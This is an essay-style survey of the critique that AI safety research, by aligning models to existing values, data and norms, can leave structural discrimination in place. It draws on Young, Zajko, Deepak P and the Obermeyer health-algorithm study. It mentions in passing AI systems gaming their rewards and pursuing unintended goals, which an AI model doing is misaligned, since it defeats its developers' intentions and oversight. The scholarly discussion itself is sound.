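# The critique that AI safety research inherits discrimination and polarisation from existing society

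## What AI safety research does and what its critics object to

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. In a narrower sense, now common, the term covers work on a few grave dangers: systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend (misalignment), people who use systems to do damage (misuse), the loss of human control, and catastrophe. Since 2023, some scholars have argued that this research uses present society as its standard, so an AI system can count as safe while it helps perpetuate discrimination and political division.

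A hypothetical case illustrates the critics' objection. A company builds a language model and tests it for months. The model refuses to help with nerve agents, resists attempts to trick it, uses no slurs and deceives nobody. A large employer then buys access and has the model rank job applicants by how closely they resemble staff who have done well at the firm. Those staff came mostly from a handful of universities and rarely took years out to care for a child or a parent, because for decades the firm hired almost nobody else. The model ranks applicants accurately by this measure, so it screens out the same kinds of people that recruiters used to reject. It has not malfunctioned, and its safety test results are still valid. Critics call this structural harm because it comes from how the firm distributes opportunity, not from a fault in the system.

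### How developers train and guard a model

People make choices at every stage of building a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes these stages. Developers and data workers first collect text and other material, much of it from the internet, then clean it by removing duplicates and trying to filter out harmful content. Filtering requires judgement because whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context, and cultural biases affect content moderation. In pre-training, developers then run the model through billions or trillions of examples. This produces a "base model" that has picked up the patterns in what people have written, including their prejudices.

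Next comes post-training, in which developers shape how the base model behaves. Much of this work is alignment, which means training a model so that its behaviour fits chosen intentions, preferences or principles. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Valenzuela and Harding's (2024) report on a meeting at Stanford, breaks it into three steps. Researchers ask people which of the model's outputs they prefer. They use the answers to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much humans would approve of any new output. Then they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The result depends heavily on who the human raters are, which outputs they see and what they are supposed to look for. Valenzuela and Harding warn that if the raters do not represent the wider population,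 RLHF could compound the biases that the model acquired in pre-training.

A constitution replaces some of that human labour with a written list of principles. A language model ranks outputs by how well they follow the principles, and developers train the reward model on those rankings. The people who draft the list therefore choose the values, instead of the raters. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote the early constitutions without input from the wider public.

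Developers put guardrails on a model by filtering its inputs and outputs and training it to refuse requests they judge harmful. They also run evaluations, in which testers probe for dangerous capabilities or try to provoke bad behaviour. Bengio and colleagues stress an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. The hiring case involves a different gap, because an evaluator could predict the model's answers perfectly without learning anything about what an employer will do with them.

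The last layer is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, find that these documents converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most companies have chosen not to include a trigger for discriminatory harm, but two frameworks do cover discrimination. The chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. The model developer Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary, non-malicious use.

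### Two fields, and how wide "safety" is

Discrimination has mostly been studied in a separate field, AI ethics research, which examines harms that AI does to people and groups, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and automated judgements for which nobody is accountable. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two fields to different origins. AI safety research grew from philosophical arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than humans. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned those worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how to supervise a system on tasks too large for people to check. AI ethics research drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Researchers from the two fields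 seldom write papers together.

How safety and ethics researchers explain failures matters more than their fields' different origins. Safety researchers tend to attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to attribute it to the history that the system has encoded and scaled up. In the hiring case, a safety researcher would check whether the model ranked applicants as the firm wished, which it did. An ethics researcher would ask whose interests the firm's wishes served. Roytburg and Miller also record a complaint from the engineering side that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the detail that someone training a model could act on.

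How far the two fields overlap depends on how one defines safety. In their study of the research literature, Silva and Oduro use the narrow definition that prevails in developers' frameworks, which covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call a similar view the "Catastrophic Conception" and find it throughout the field's descriptions of itself. The main stated reason for creating the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced.

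Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition, with three classes of risk. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads through a society, and the 2026 edition covers two of them, effects on the labour market and on people's capacity to make their own choices. A footnote in that edition explains that its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also addressed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, because it focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and leaves the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. That division of labour is defensible, but it means that the best-known wide account of AI safety no longer covers bias, the heading under which the hiring case would most naturally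 fall. Nor does the hiring case obviously count as a systemic risk, because the glossary defines those risks by how AI *changes* behaviour, organisations or social structures, and the problem at the invented firm is that its hiring stayed the same.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend an even wider definition. On their "Safety Conception", research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from the development and deployment of AI systems. The hiring case clearly falls within this definition. They think many safety researchers would probably agree with it if asked, but they find papers, definitions and mission statements from the field that treat catastrophe as its only or main concern. How the field is defined helps determine which researchers collaborate and whom governments consult as experts.

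Some of what the critics want still falls outside AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. On their account, safety researchers also assume that a given outcome is harmful and measurable, and much critical scholarship disputes those assumptions.

### The critique and where it comes from

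Critics say that developers train models on people's writing and preferences, test them for faults and catastrophic misuse, and call the result safe. They argue that where the writing, the preferences and the institutions that adopt the model already put some groups at a disadvantage, a model that fits all three well will perpetuate the disadvantage, and the label "safe" will make it harder to challenge. In their view, better engineering alone cannot fix this, because part of the problem is who sets the standard and who profits from the system. The critics are engineers who take a sociotechnical view, decolonial and feminist scholars, scholars in Black studies, and political economists.

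Critics made this argument before it became prominent. Deb Raji and Roel Dobbe wrote a sociotechnical reply to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that every technological system is political and needs continuing citizen participation to be safe for the people it affects. American policy has not always separated safety from discrimination either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights covered discrimination and bias under safe and effective systems, and contrasts this with SB 1047, a later California bill on AI safety.

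In 2023 governments adopted "AI safety" as the name for their aims. The United Kingdom put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and convened an international summit at Bletchley Park. That July, *Science* published an early statement of the critique in its present form, *AI safety on whose terms?* by Lazar and Nelson (2023), a philosopher at the Australian National University and a former acting director of the White House science office. They noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate to the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which treats a system as its software together with the people, rules and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. *Why AI Safety Requires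 a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, describes the accountability of AI companies and the range of people with a say as central to Lazar and Nelson's case.

Lazar and Nelson's proposal for doing AI safety properly covers potential dangers as well as current ones, so someone who worries mainly about catastrophe could accept it. Others were warier of the term "AI safety" itself. In a speech at the time of the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to the most vulnerable. Chen (2023) argued in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that even this broad speech anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI".

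The four groups agree more on what they criticise than on what they propose. The sociotechnical engineers stay closest to the field they criticise. They borrow from safety engineering, where investigators of plane crashes and industrial accidents routinely examine managers, procedures and incentives as well as machinery. Raji and Dobbe, for instance, used real cases to show how AI systems and their safety mechanisms fail.

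Decolonial scholars look at who bears the burdens of AI and who gets to define its risks. At the Stanford meeting, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that AI developers rely on cheap labour from the Global South while leaving people there out of the assessment of AI systems. She also warned that structural harm can persist despite greater inclusion, a warning that applies to many proposed remedies. Feminist scholars raise related questions about whose experience counts. Aaron Snoswell, writing in The Conversation in July 2023, complained that alignment research had few women or members of other marginalised groups, although these groups had historically driven progress in understanding technology's effects on society. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of discrimination combine in ways no single category captures, and participants at the Stanford meeting objected that researchers often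 formalise it too crudely to reflect the harm.

Silva and Oduro make the most radical version of the critique, drawing on Black studies. They build on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought mistakes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, for the human being in general. They claim that AI safety researchers see catastrophe in harms that would reach this man, but classify harms to Black people as "bias". They also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the safety movement's ideas back to eugenics. Even if that history is correct, a case against today's methods needs evidence about those methods, which Silva and Oduro set out to gather separately from the published research.

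Political economists ask who owns AI and who gains from it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that public debate about runaway AI pushes aside disputes over data ownership, energy, water and labour, and gives authority to industry insiders. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) raises a similar concern but is more constructive, calling for support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose creative work is used as training data.

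One argument for the critics comes from technical safety research. Suppose a designer cares about many things but can give a system only some of them to maximise. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under mild assumptions, a system that optimises the incomplete list hard enough will eventually produce arbitrarily bad results by the designer's full standard, because it draws resources away from everything the list omits. At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell proposed interpreting the omitted items as people. In that case, a group that developers leave out would end up worse off than before, as well as missing the benefits. Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members doubted how well the formal details fit real systems, and noted that the conclusion may fail if the things people care about are not independent of one another.

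### Three ways of taking values as given

Critics object that AI safety research takes human values as given. This objection covers three different practices, and a reply that answers it for one may not answer it for the others.

A developer may copy what people now prefer. RLHF does this fairly directly, because it trains a model to maximise predicted human approval. In the invented firm, a model trained on recruiters' approval would learn to produce the shortlists that recruiters already liked. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes beyond the usual worry that people disagree. It argues that human preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction even when they are coherent and locally legitimate, and that developers should therefore not align AI to aggregated preferences at all.

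A developer may instead follow present law and public norms. NVIDIA's framework does this by making *unlawful* discrimination the trigger. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, has proposed "normative alignment", in which a system conforms to the norms of the community that uses it, perhaps by learning from stories, which show what conduct a culture expects. Developers then don't have to write down a single set of values for everyone, but the system also adopts whatever the community tolerates. For example, an employer that favours graduates of a few universities may break neither the law nor local custom. Riedl acknowledged that there is no technical way yet to ensure that norms serving minorities are included. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a variant in which all relevant stakeholders would negotiate the standards for a system. This partly avoids the objection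 because they could agree on something better than current practice, though how much better would depend on who had bargaining power.

A developer may also leave "values" undefined. The glossary in the report by Bengio and colleagues defines alignment by human intentions, values or norms, and adds that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. That describes usage accurately, but as a goal for a product it leaves open whose values the system should follow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that universal talk of human values, and of "benefiting humanity", obscures which values a system should follow in the many situations where people use it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that the goal may change because AI systems can alter the preferences by which people judge them, though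 it does not conclude that alignment research lacks value. When the developer doesn't define the values, the customer does, as at the invented firm, where "a good candidate" kept the meaning it had in past personnel records.

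## Technical harm and structural harm

The model at the invented firm disadvantaged applicants without malfunctioning. Critics of AI safety research describe such cases by distinguishing technical harm from structural harm. Technical harm comes from a fault in a system's design, training or security, as when a loan model misreads a decimal point and turns away solvent borrowers. Changing the system could in principle remove this kind of harm. Structural harm comes from how institutions, markets and norms distribute power, and a system can perpetuate it while working as intended. The fullest account of how structural harm arises comes from political philosophy and predates the argument about AI safety.

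### Injustice without a culprit

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), the political theorist Iris Marion Young told the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. Sandy looks for a flat closer to work, but the few near the mall are too expensive, and most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the far side of the city. She puts her savings into a down payment on a car and settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent. She no longer has the money and faces homelessness.

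Nobody in this story broke a rule, and an agent at the apartment-finding service even went out of his way to help. The old landlord could have refused to sell or found Sandy another home, but neither law nor custom requires this of landlords. Young also denies that Sandy merely had bad luck, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale non-profit building. Affluent professionals who move back to the centre give investors a reason to convert buildings like hers. The professionals, investors, lenders and planners all pursue their own ends within accepted rules, and together they leave some people with very poor options.

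Young defined structural injustice more exactly in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). It exists when people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while the same actions enable others to dominate or give them access to abundant resources. Constraint alone is not enough, since every social structure constrains people. Young also distinguished structural injustice from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberate repression.

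This account makes it hard to say who is responsible. Courts and ordinary morality mostly use what Young calls a liability model, which assigns responsibility for past harm to an agent who caused it voluntarily and knowingly. The model treats harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, which punishment or compensation should restore, but in Sandy's case the normal state is itself the problem. Young therefore adds a "social connection model", under which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. In her main example, the clothing trade, a shopper who buys a shirt sewn in a sweatshop is not guilty of what happened there, but she takes part in the process that produced it and has reason to help reform it. The liability model still applies to a manager who hires thugs to beat workers, although convicting him does not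 absolve the multinational whose orders the factory fills.

One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replies that responsibility varies with the gravity of the injustice and with a person's privilege, connection to the injustice, power over it and interest in changing it. *Two forms of responsibility* (Beck, 2020) agrees that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility but rejects several assumptions behind Young's two models. Someone can therefore accept Young's diagnosis of Sandy's situation without accepting her whole theory of who should act.

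Young's point about the normal state also applies to software, though she was not writing about it. If the behaviour that a system's makers expect is itself unjust, a tester who reports only departures from that behaviour will not report the injustice.

### What "safe" can mean

Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, ranks the meanings of "safe" by level. At the lowest level, safe software works as expected because developers have found and removed its bugs. Deepak P thinks this only restates the familiar need for quality control. At the next level, the software also withstands malicious people. Developers pursue this through "red teaming", where a team attacks the system before release so that colleagues can fix its weaknesses. Higher still, a safe system has no undesirable effects, though Deepak P argues that in everyday use, people call an operation safe when nothing unexpected or undesirable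 happens *visibly*.

Deepak P illustrates the gap with a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race but do not explicitly involve either. This may not be a bug, because nobody told the developers to look for every possible correlation with a protected characteristic, and it is not evidently a security failure either. Catching it may depend on the applicant, who usually bears the burden of proof and may have no evidence if the system gives no reasons. He concludes that, because AI safety does not appear to require transparency, a system that causes structural harm can pass as safe as long as nobody can plainly see the harm.

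A developer could disclose the code and training data, the objective the system pursues (profit, for instance), or the justification for each decision. As Deepak P observes, the 2023 American executive order instead asked developers to share safety results with the government, but that would not have helped the applicant.

His argument works well for concealed discrimination but less well as a general account of structural harm, because Sandy can see her predicament clearly and many ordinary bugs are invisible. The invented firm could publish its whole ranking method and keep using it. Rejected applicants would then know why they had lost, but they would still need a law or a sympathetic employer to change anything. Deepak P also draws his picture of AI safety largely from governments and summits. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) had already reported that researchers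 placed special emphasis on interpretability, which means giving people insight into how an algorithm behaves. Still, a developer can gain that insight without sharing it with rejected applicants.

### Less bias, same inequality

In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) finds that people who complain of "bias" in AI may mean either of two things. They may mean that a system is inaccurate, which better data and models can often correct. Or they may mean that it produces a pattern they consider undesirable, which even a perfectly accurate system can do. For example, an image search for a male-dominated occupation may return pictures of men. Zajko borrows the term "unequal ground truth" for such cases, in which the data correctly record an unequal society.

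For this reason he holds that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression, by which he means arrangements such as racism or colonialism that keep some groups disadvantaged and others advantaged. In a world without bias, he points out, predatory lenders could target everybody equally. He also gives the example of Canada, where an algorithm might stop an employer from rejecting an Indigenous applicant because of her ethnicity, but such rejections are a fairly minor part of what keeps Indigenous people worse off. Governments took their land and gave them inferior schooling, health care and basic infrastructure, and Indigenous children are much more likely than other children to grow up in poverty.

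This reflects a disagreement about equality. Equality of opportunity, in its usual formal version, requires employers to give equally qualified candidates an equal chance. Substantive equality also requires someone to correct the disadvantages that made the qualifications unequal. Engineers who build the formal version into a hiring system have taken a political position, whether or not they see it that way. Zajko calls their approach "conservative" in the sense that it conserves the existing order. He grants that parts of that order are worth keeping and that radical change can be dangerous, so a critic who shows that a system reproduces a social pattern must also show that the pattern is unjust.

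In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby and colleagues (2022) reviewed computing research on harm and used it to build a taxonomy for practitioners. They found the most agreement and the deepest work on representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group, and allocative harms, such as unfair shares of jobs or loans. In other areas, they found gaps where the literature probably understates the range of harms. These categories are based on a harm's effect, not its cause. A refused loan is an allocative harm whether it results from a coding error or generations of low pay, so the same category can include both technical and structural harms.

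### Structural risk in the safety literature

AI safety researchers have their own structural notion of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when somebody abuses a technology or a system fails. Their counterexample was a disputed but prominent interpretation of the First World War. On this account, European railways worked as their builders intended, but their interlocking schedules meant that a state that mobilised at all had to do it quickly and completely, which helped to bring on the war.

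To identify a structural risk, they ask whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference. If not, the risk lies in the situation. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They say AI may change the situation people act in, for example by helping states track one another's missile submarines, so that even a defensively minded government feels pressure to strike early. The situation may also shape the AI. In a fatal crash in 2018, an Uber self-driving car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

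Dafoe later co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. It adds that "no human or AI intends" these harms and that they develop slowly enough, in principle, for people to counteract them. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because the remedies often need new norms or institutions, and people may first have to settle politically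 what would count as a solution. They focus on harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, but say that other risks also matter.

This is very close in form to Young's account. People act normally, nobody intends the result, and correcting one person would change little. Rohin Shah wrote, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Young says much the same about the housing shortage that traps Sandy.

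The safety researchers leave out the people who gain from structural harm. Young's definition requires that the process that deprives some people also empowers or enriches others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe structural risks as "collective risks", which even rival nations would benefit from working together to reduce. That is plausible for an accidental nuclear war, which everyone loses, but much less so for a housing market or a pay system, where the people who now benefit may lose something from reform and have reason to resist it. Shah and colleagues do include domination among their examples, in the form of entrenched dictatorship. But they mention growing inequality only as something that makes a democracy harder to run, and they do not list the oppression of one group by another within an existing democracy.

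They deal with discrimination under misalignment instead. Their example is a system that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups, and they suggest this happens because part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thought "accidental algorithmic bias" was a suitable problem for single companies or countries to work on. Both treat discrimination as technical harm, which it often is. But the cause suggested for the loan example does not explain a lender's model that applies the same rule to everybody and turns down more people from a group that has less money because of past discrimination.

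Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention segregation once, in a list of bad outcomes that can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. This is an incomplete description of segregation in American cities. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) points to the laws and practices that separated neighbourhoods by race, and some of the people who made those laws presumably intended the result. Young's account faces a similar difficulty because she treats deliberate state repression separately, but she adds that reformers must study how past policies created the conditions under which people now act.

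### What a perfect repair would leave

One can test the distinction by imagining that engineers repair a system perfectly and then asking what harm remains.

Suppose they repair the system that rejected Deepak P's applicant, so that race, gender and proxies for them no longer affect its decisions. A woman whom the old system would have rejected for her gender now gets an interview, which is a real gain. But the repair doesn't answer Zajko's question about why some kinds of people tend to be better qualified. The quality of a child's schooling may depend on where she lives, early advantages accumulate, and no hiring algorithm can separate a candidate's own efforts from her circumstances. At the invented firm, the repair might end the penalty for years spent caring for a child but leave the preference for a handful of universities in place.

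Deepak P calls the applicant's rejection "a harm of misalignment" because, he says, the system does not sufficiently reflect the public consensus that nobody should suffer for a protected characteristic. This complicates his criticism of AI safety research, since alignment is one of the field's central aims. If the rejection is misalignment, then better alignment would prevent it, and his complaint is really that nobody is required to look for such failures. The consensus he appeals to covers rejecting a woman for her gender, but there is no comparable agreement that employers must make up for a poor school. The hiring case therefore contains both a technical harm and a structural one, and his example of the technical harm does not establish the structural one.

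Predictive policing is harder to judge. From the 1960s, police in Kansas City used a computer system to help decide where to deploy officers. It used the race of people they had arrested and the number of crimes in each area. Birhane and colleagues write that it increased surveillance and policing, with devastating effects on the city's Black population. If poverty and segregation had concentrated crime in certain neighbourhoods, a tool that never used race and forecast every crime correctly would still send officers there. It would not change how the officers behaved when they arrived, or whether the city should have spent the money on something other than police. Zajko asks what happens when agents of the state, equipped with more accurate tools, themselves create insecurity and injustice.

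A correct forecast would still spare people some needless stops in streets that would otherwise be wrongly flagged, and residents who suffer from crime may want officers nearby. The remaining harm depends on police conduct and on the alternatives to policing, and the tool's accuracy doesn't measure either.

An algorithm that sets wages can cause harm without having a technical fault to repair. If a delivery platform's algorithm is designed to increase profit by offering the lowest pay a worker will accept for each job, a better version would find still lower offers. Deepak P includes gig-work pay "optimized for platform profits" among his examples of harm, and cites a 2023 *Guardian* report that half of Britain's gig workers earned less than the minimum wage. That figure does not show how much of the low pay is due to algorithms, but the example does not depend on it.

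A programmer could add a minimum payment to such a system in an afternoon, but the owner has no reason to ask for one and may fear losing business to a cheaper rival. Young describes the same problem among small garment manufacturers, who say they would go out of business if they paid more. She notes the usual argument that a legal minimum wage lets decent employers pay properly without losing out to less scrupulous ones. In this case, legislators have to require the change, although engineers would make it.

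Deepak P calls both such wage systems and racist policing algorithms "intentionally harmful". That fits poorly with Young's account, in which no one intends the outcome. An owner who knowingly sets poverty wages looks more like a culprit under the liability model. This section's definition of structural harm is wider than Young's structural injustice, and it covers the owner's choice to the extent that accepted rules permit it and the market makes it profitable.

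The best-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial system that helps health providers choose patients with complex needs for extra care. Such systems affect millions of people across the industry. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, as shown by signs of uncontrolled illness. The paper estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Removing the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving that help from 17.7 to 46.5.

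The problem was that the algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that because Black patients have unequal access to care, the health system spends less money on them than on white patients. In a hypothetical case, two patients are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 worth of care next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will receive $7,000 worth. An algorithm that offers extra help to anyone above $8,000 will pass over the second patient, even if it predicts both costs exactly.

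The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the two sides then worked together on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions a patient would have. On one measure, this reduced the bias by 86 per cent. Removing all of the bias would still have left in place the unequal access to care that made cost a misleading measure, though extra help for more Black patients presumably offsets some of that inequality.

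So the harm had a structural cause but a largely technical remedy. The two definitions allow this, because a harm that originates in unequal institutions can still reach people through a design choice that someone can change. Safety researchers have met a similar problem. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a category reserved for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. It is more useful to ask separately what produced a harm and what would reduce it.

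Birhane and colleagues warn that "debiasing" a dataset can do harm by making the problem look solved, which discourages work on its causes. The danger is real, but the health case is a reason not to turn the warning into a rule against debiasing. Leaving the algorithm unchanged would have kept extra care from sick people without improving access.

The repair was possible partly because the buyers, which were health systems, wanted to find patients with complex needs. Cost was a poor measure of those needs, so the researchers could show the manufacturer that the algorithm failed by its customers' own standard. The same approach might fix some of the problems at the invented firm, because a firm that wants capable staff may find that a degree from a favoured university is a poor guide to ability. The platform's algorithm has no such fault by its owner's standard, because the owner wants cheap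 labour and the algorithm provides it.

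## The argument that safe AI can still reproduce oppression

The delivery platform's algorithm and the invented firm's ranking model both do what their owners want, and both leave other people worse off. Critics of AI safety research think such cases are typical. Their main argument, the reproduction argument, is that AI aligned to existing values carries forward the injustice in those values. It has four premises:

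1. Existing values, norms and data bear the marks of unjust arrangements.
2. Safety methods take these values, norms and data as the standard a system must meet.
3. A system that meets the standard acts on it at scale, and so helps to maintain the arrangements.
4. Safety tests do not register this effect.

The conclusion is that AI meeting the field's standard of safety may reproduce oppression, in Zajko's sense of arrangements that keep some groups disadvantaged and others advantaged. The word "may" makes this fairly easy to defend, because the premises need to hold for only some safe systems, and the hiring case comes close to being one. Critics who think AI safety research *generally* entrenches oppression need the premises to hold for most systems, which is much harder to show.

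Peter and Devlin (2025) give the most compact version of this argument in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*. They argue that language models reproduce harms to marginalised groups "because of who they are aligned with", and not merely because alignment has failed. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that powerful institutions shape what people accept as knowledge, and that this knowledge in turn makes the institutions' power look normal. Only wealthy organisations can train a powerful model. Those organisations decide which answers count as helpful or harmful, and the model repeats their choices to a very large audience. If this is right, technically better alignment to the same people would not help.

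### Unjust values, and values that condemn injustice

Data record past injustice, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the standard examples. A model may give low ratings to job applicants from groups that were scarce in a firm's past hiring data, and a crime-prediction model may keep labelling an area dangerous if police watched it too closely in the past.

Injustice may also affect people's values, though this is less obvious because someone could hold sound values in an unjust society. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) supports the claim with the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. They may then want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. A system that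 serves their preferences would be acting on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) argues that colonial rulers changed what colonised peoples believed about right and wrong, and that a company repeats this when it treats Western ethics as universally correct and builds it into a model that others cannot modify. If Sen and Varshney are right, developers cannot avoid reproducing oppression just by surveying disadvantaged people, because oppression may have shaped their answers too.

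But the same societies also condemn discrimination, so their existing values are not entirely unjust. Laws forbid it, and developers' training rules often do as well. Deepak P himself relied on a public consensus against it when he called his job applicant's rejection a misalignment. A model could even be stricter than the public by resisting a common prejudice, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that people might then accuse it of failing to represent human values.

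Critics can reply that people condemn some forms of discrimination and tolerate others. At the invented firm, a rule against sex discrimination would stop the model from marking women down for being women, but it would leave the preference for a handful of universities alone, because many people think that preference is fair. This reply defends a narrower premise, that alignment to present norms is most likely to reproduce injustices that a society has not recognised, or recognises but tolerates. But in those cases critics cannot appeal to general agreement, so they have to argue that a widely accepted practice is wrong.

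### Standards better than present opinion

Alignment theorists have long rejected the idea that AI should simply copy what people want. Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they prefer), informed preferences, interests, and values. He objects to revealed preferences partly because of Sen's point, and partly because people want things that harm them and sometimes want to control or hurt others. He also argues that what people choose cannot settle what they ought to choose, because people may be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough.

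Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts. An AI that followed them would avoid many mistakes, but Gabriel, citing David Hume, notes that a rational and well-informed person can still want something cruel. He turns instead to principles that people with different moral outlooks could each accept for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are one candidate. Gabriel adds that developers may have to build in constraints against oppressive practices even where most of a society supports those practices.

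Yudkowsky (2004), one of the founders of AI safety research, made a much more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because in the sense that matters he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition, and extends the idea from factual mistakes to moral ones. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then his volition does not include the murder.

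In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. It would not simply follow the majority, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. That would give a minority some protection against careless prejudice, but less against prejudice that people hold firmly and on reflection.

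A constitution is a more modest way to improve on present preferences, because its drafters can choose to forbid things that raters approve of.

Critics have two good replies. The first is that these are mostly proposals. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* observes that, in practice, efforts to align AI rely heavily on human preferences. The second is that somebody has to choose how to idealise people. In *The Limits of Immanent Critique*, Fraser (2023) describes an old objection, which she traces to Hegel, to theories that derive moral principles from what reasonable people would agree to in some special situation. Anyone using such a theory must know which situation is the right one, which is hard to know without already knowing which principles are correct. Similarly, someone must decide whether Fred's better self is the one without the hatred or the one without the scruples.

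Yudkowsky answers that Fred's own wishes about what kind of person to be should settle this. But he admits that programmers have to choose a starting point and that their choice could make a huge difference: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Human rights avoid some of this, because people have already negotiated and endorsed them. But Gabriel notes that rights not to be harmed have wide support and leave many questions open, while rights to vital goods and services would give developers more guidance but have much less support around the world. The harms in Zajko's Canadian example and in Young's story of Sandy come largely from a lack of such goods (schooling, health care and housing), so the principles with the widest support offer the least help with structural harm.

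Premise 2 is therefore plausible as a claim about what developers do, but it is not true of alignment as such, because a developer could train a model towards standards that most people do not yet meet.

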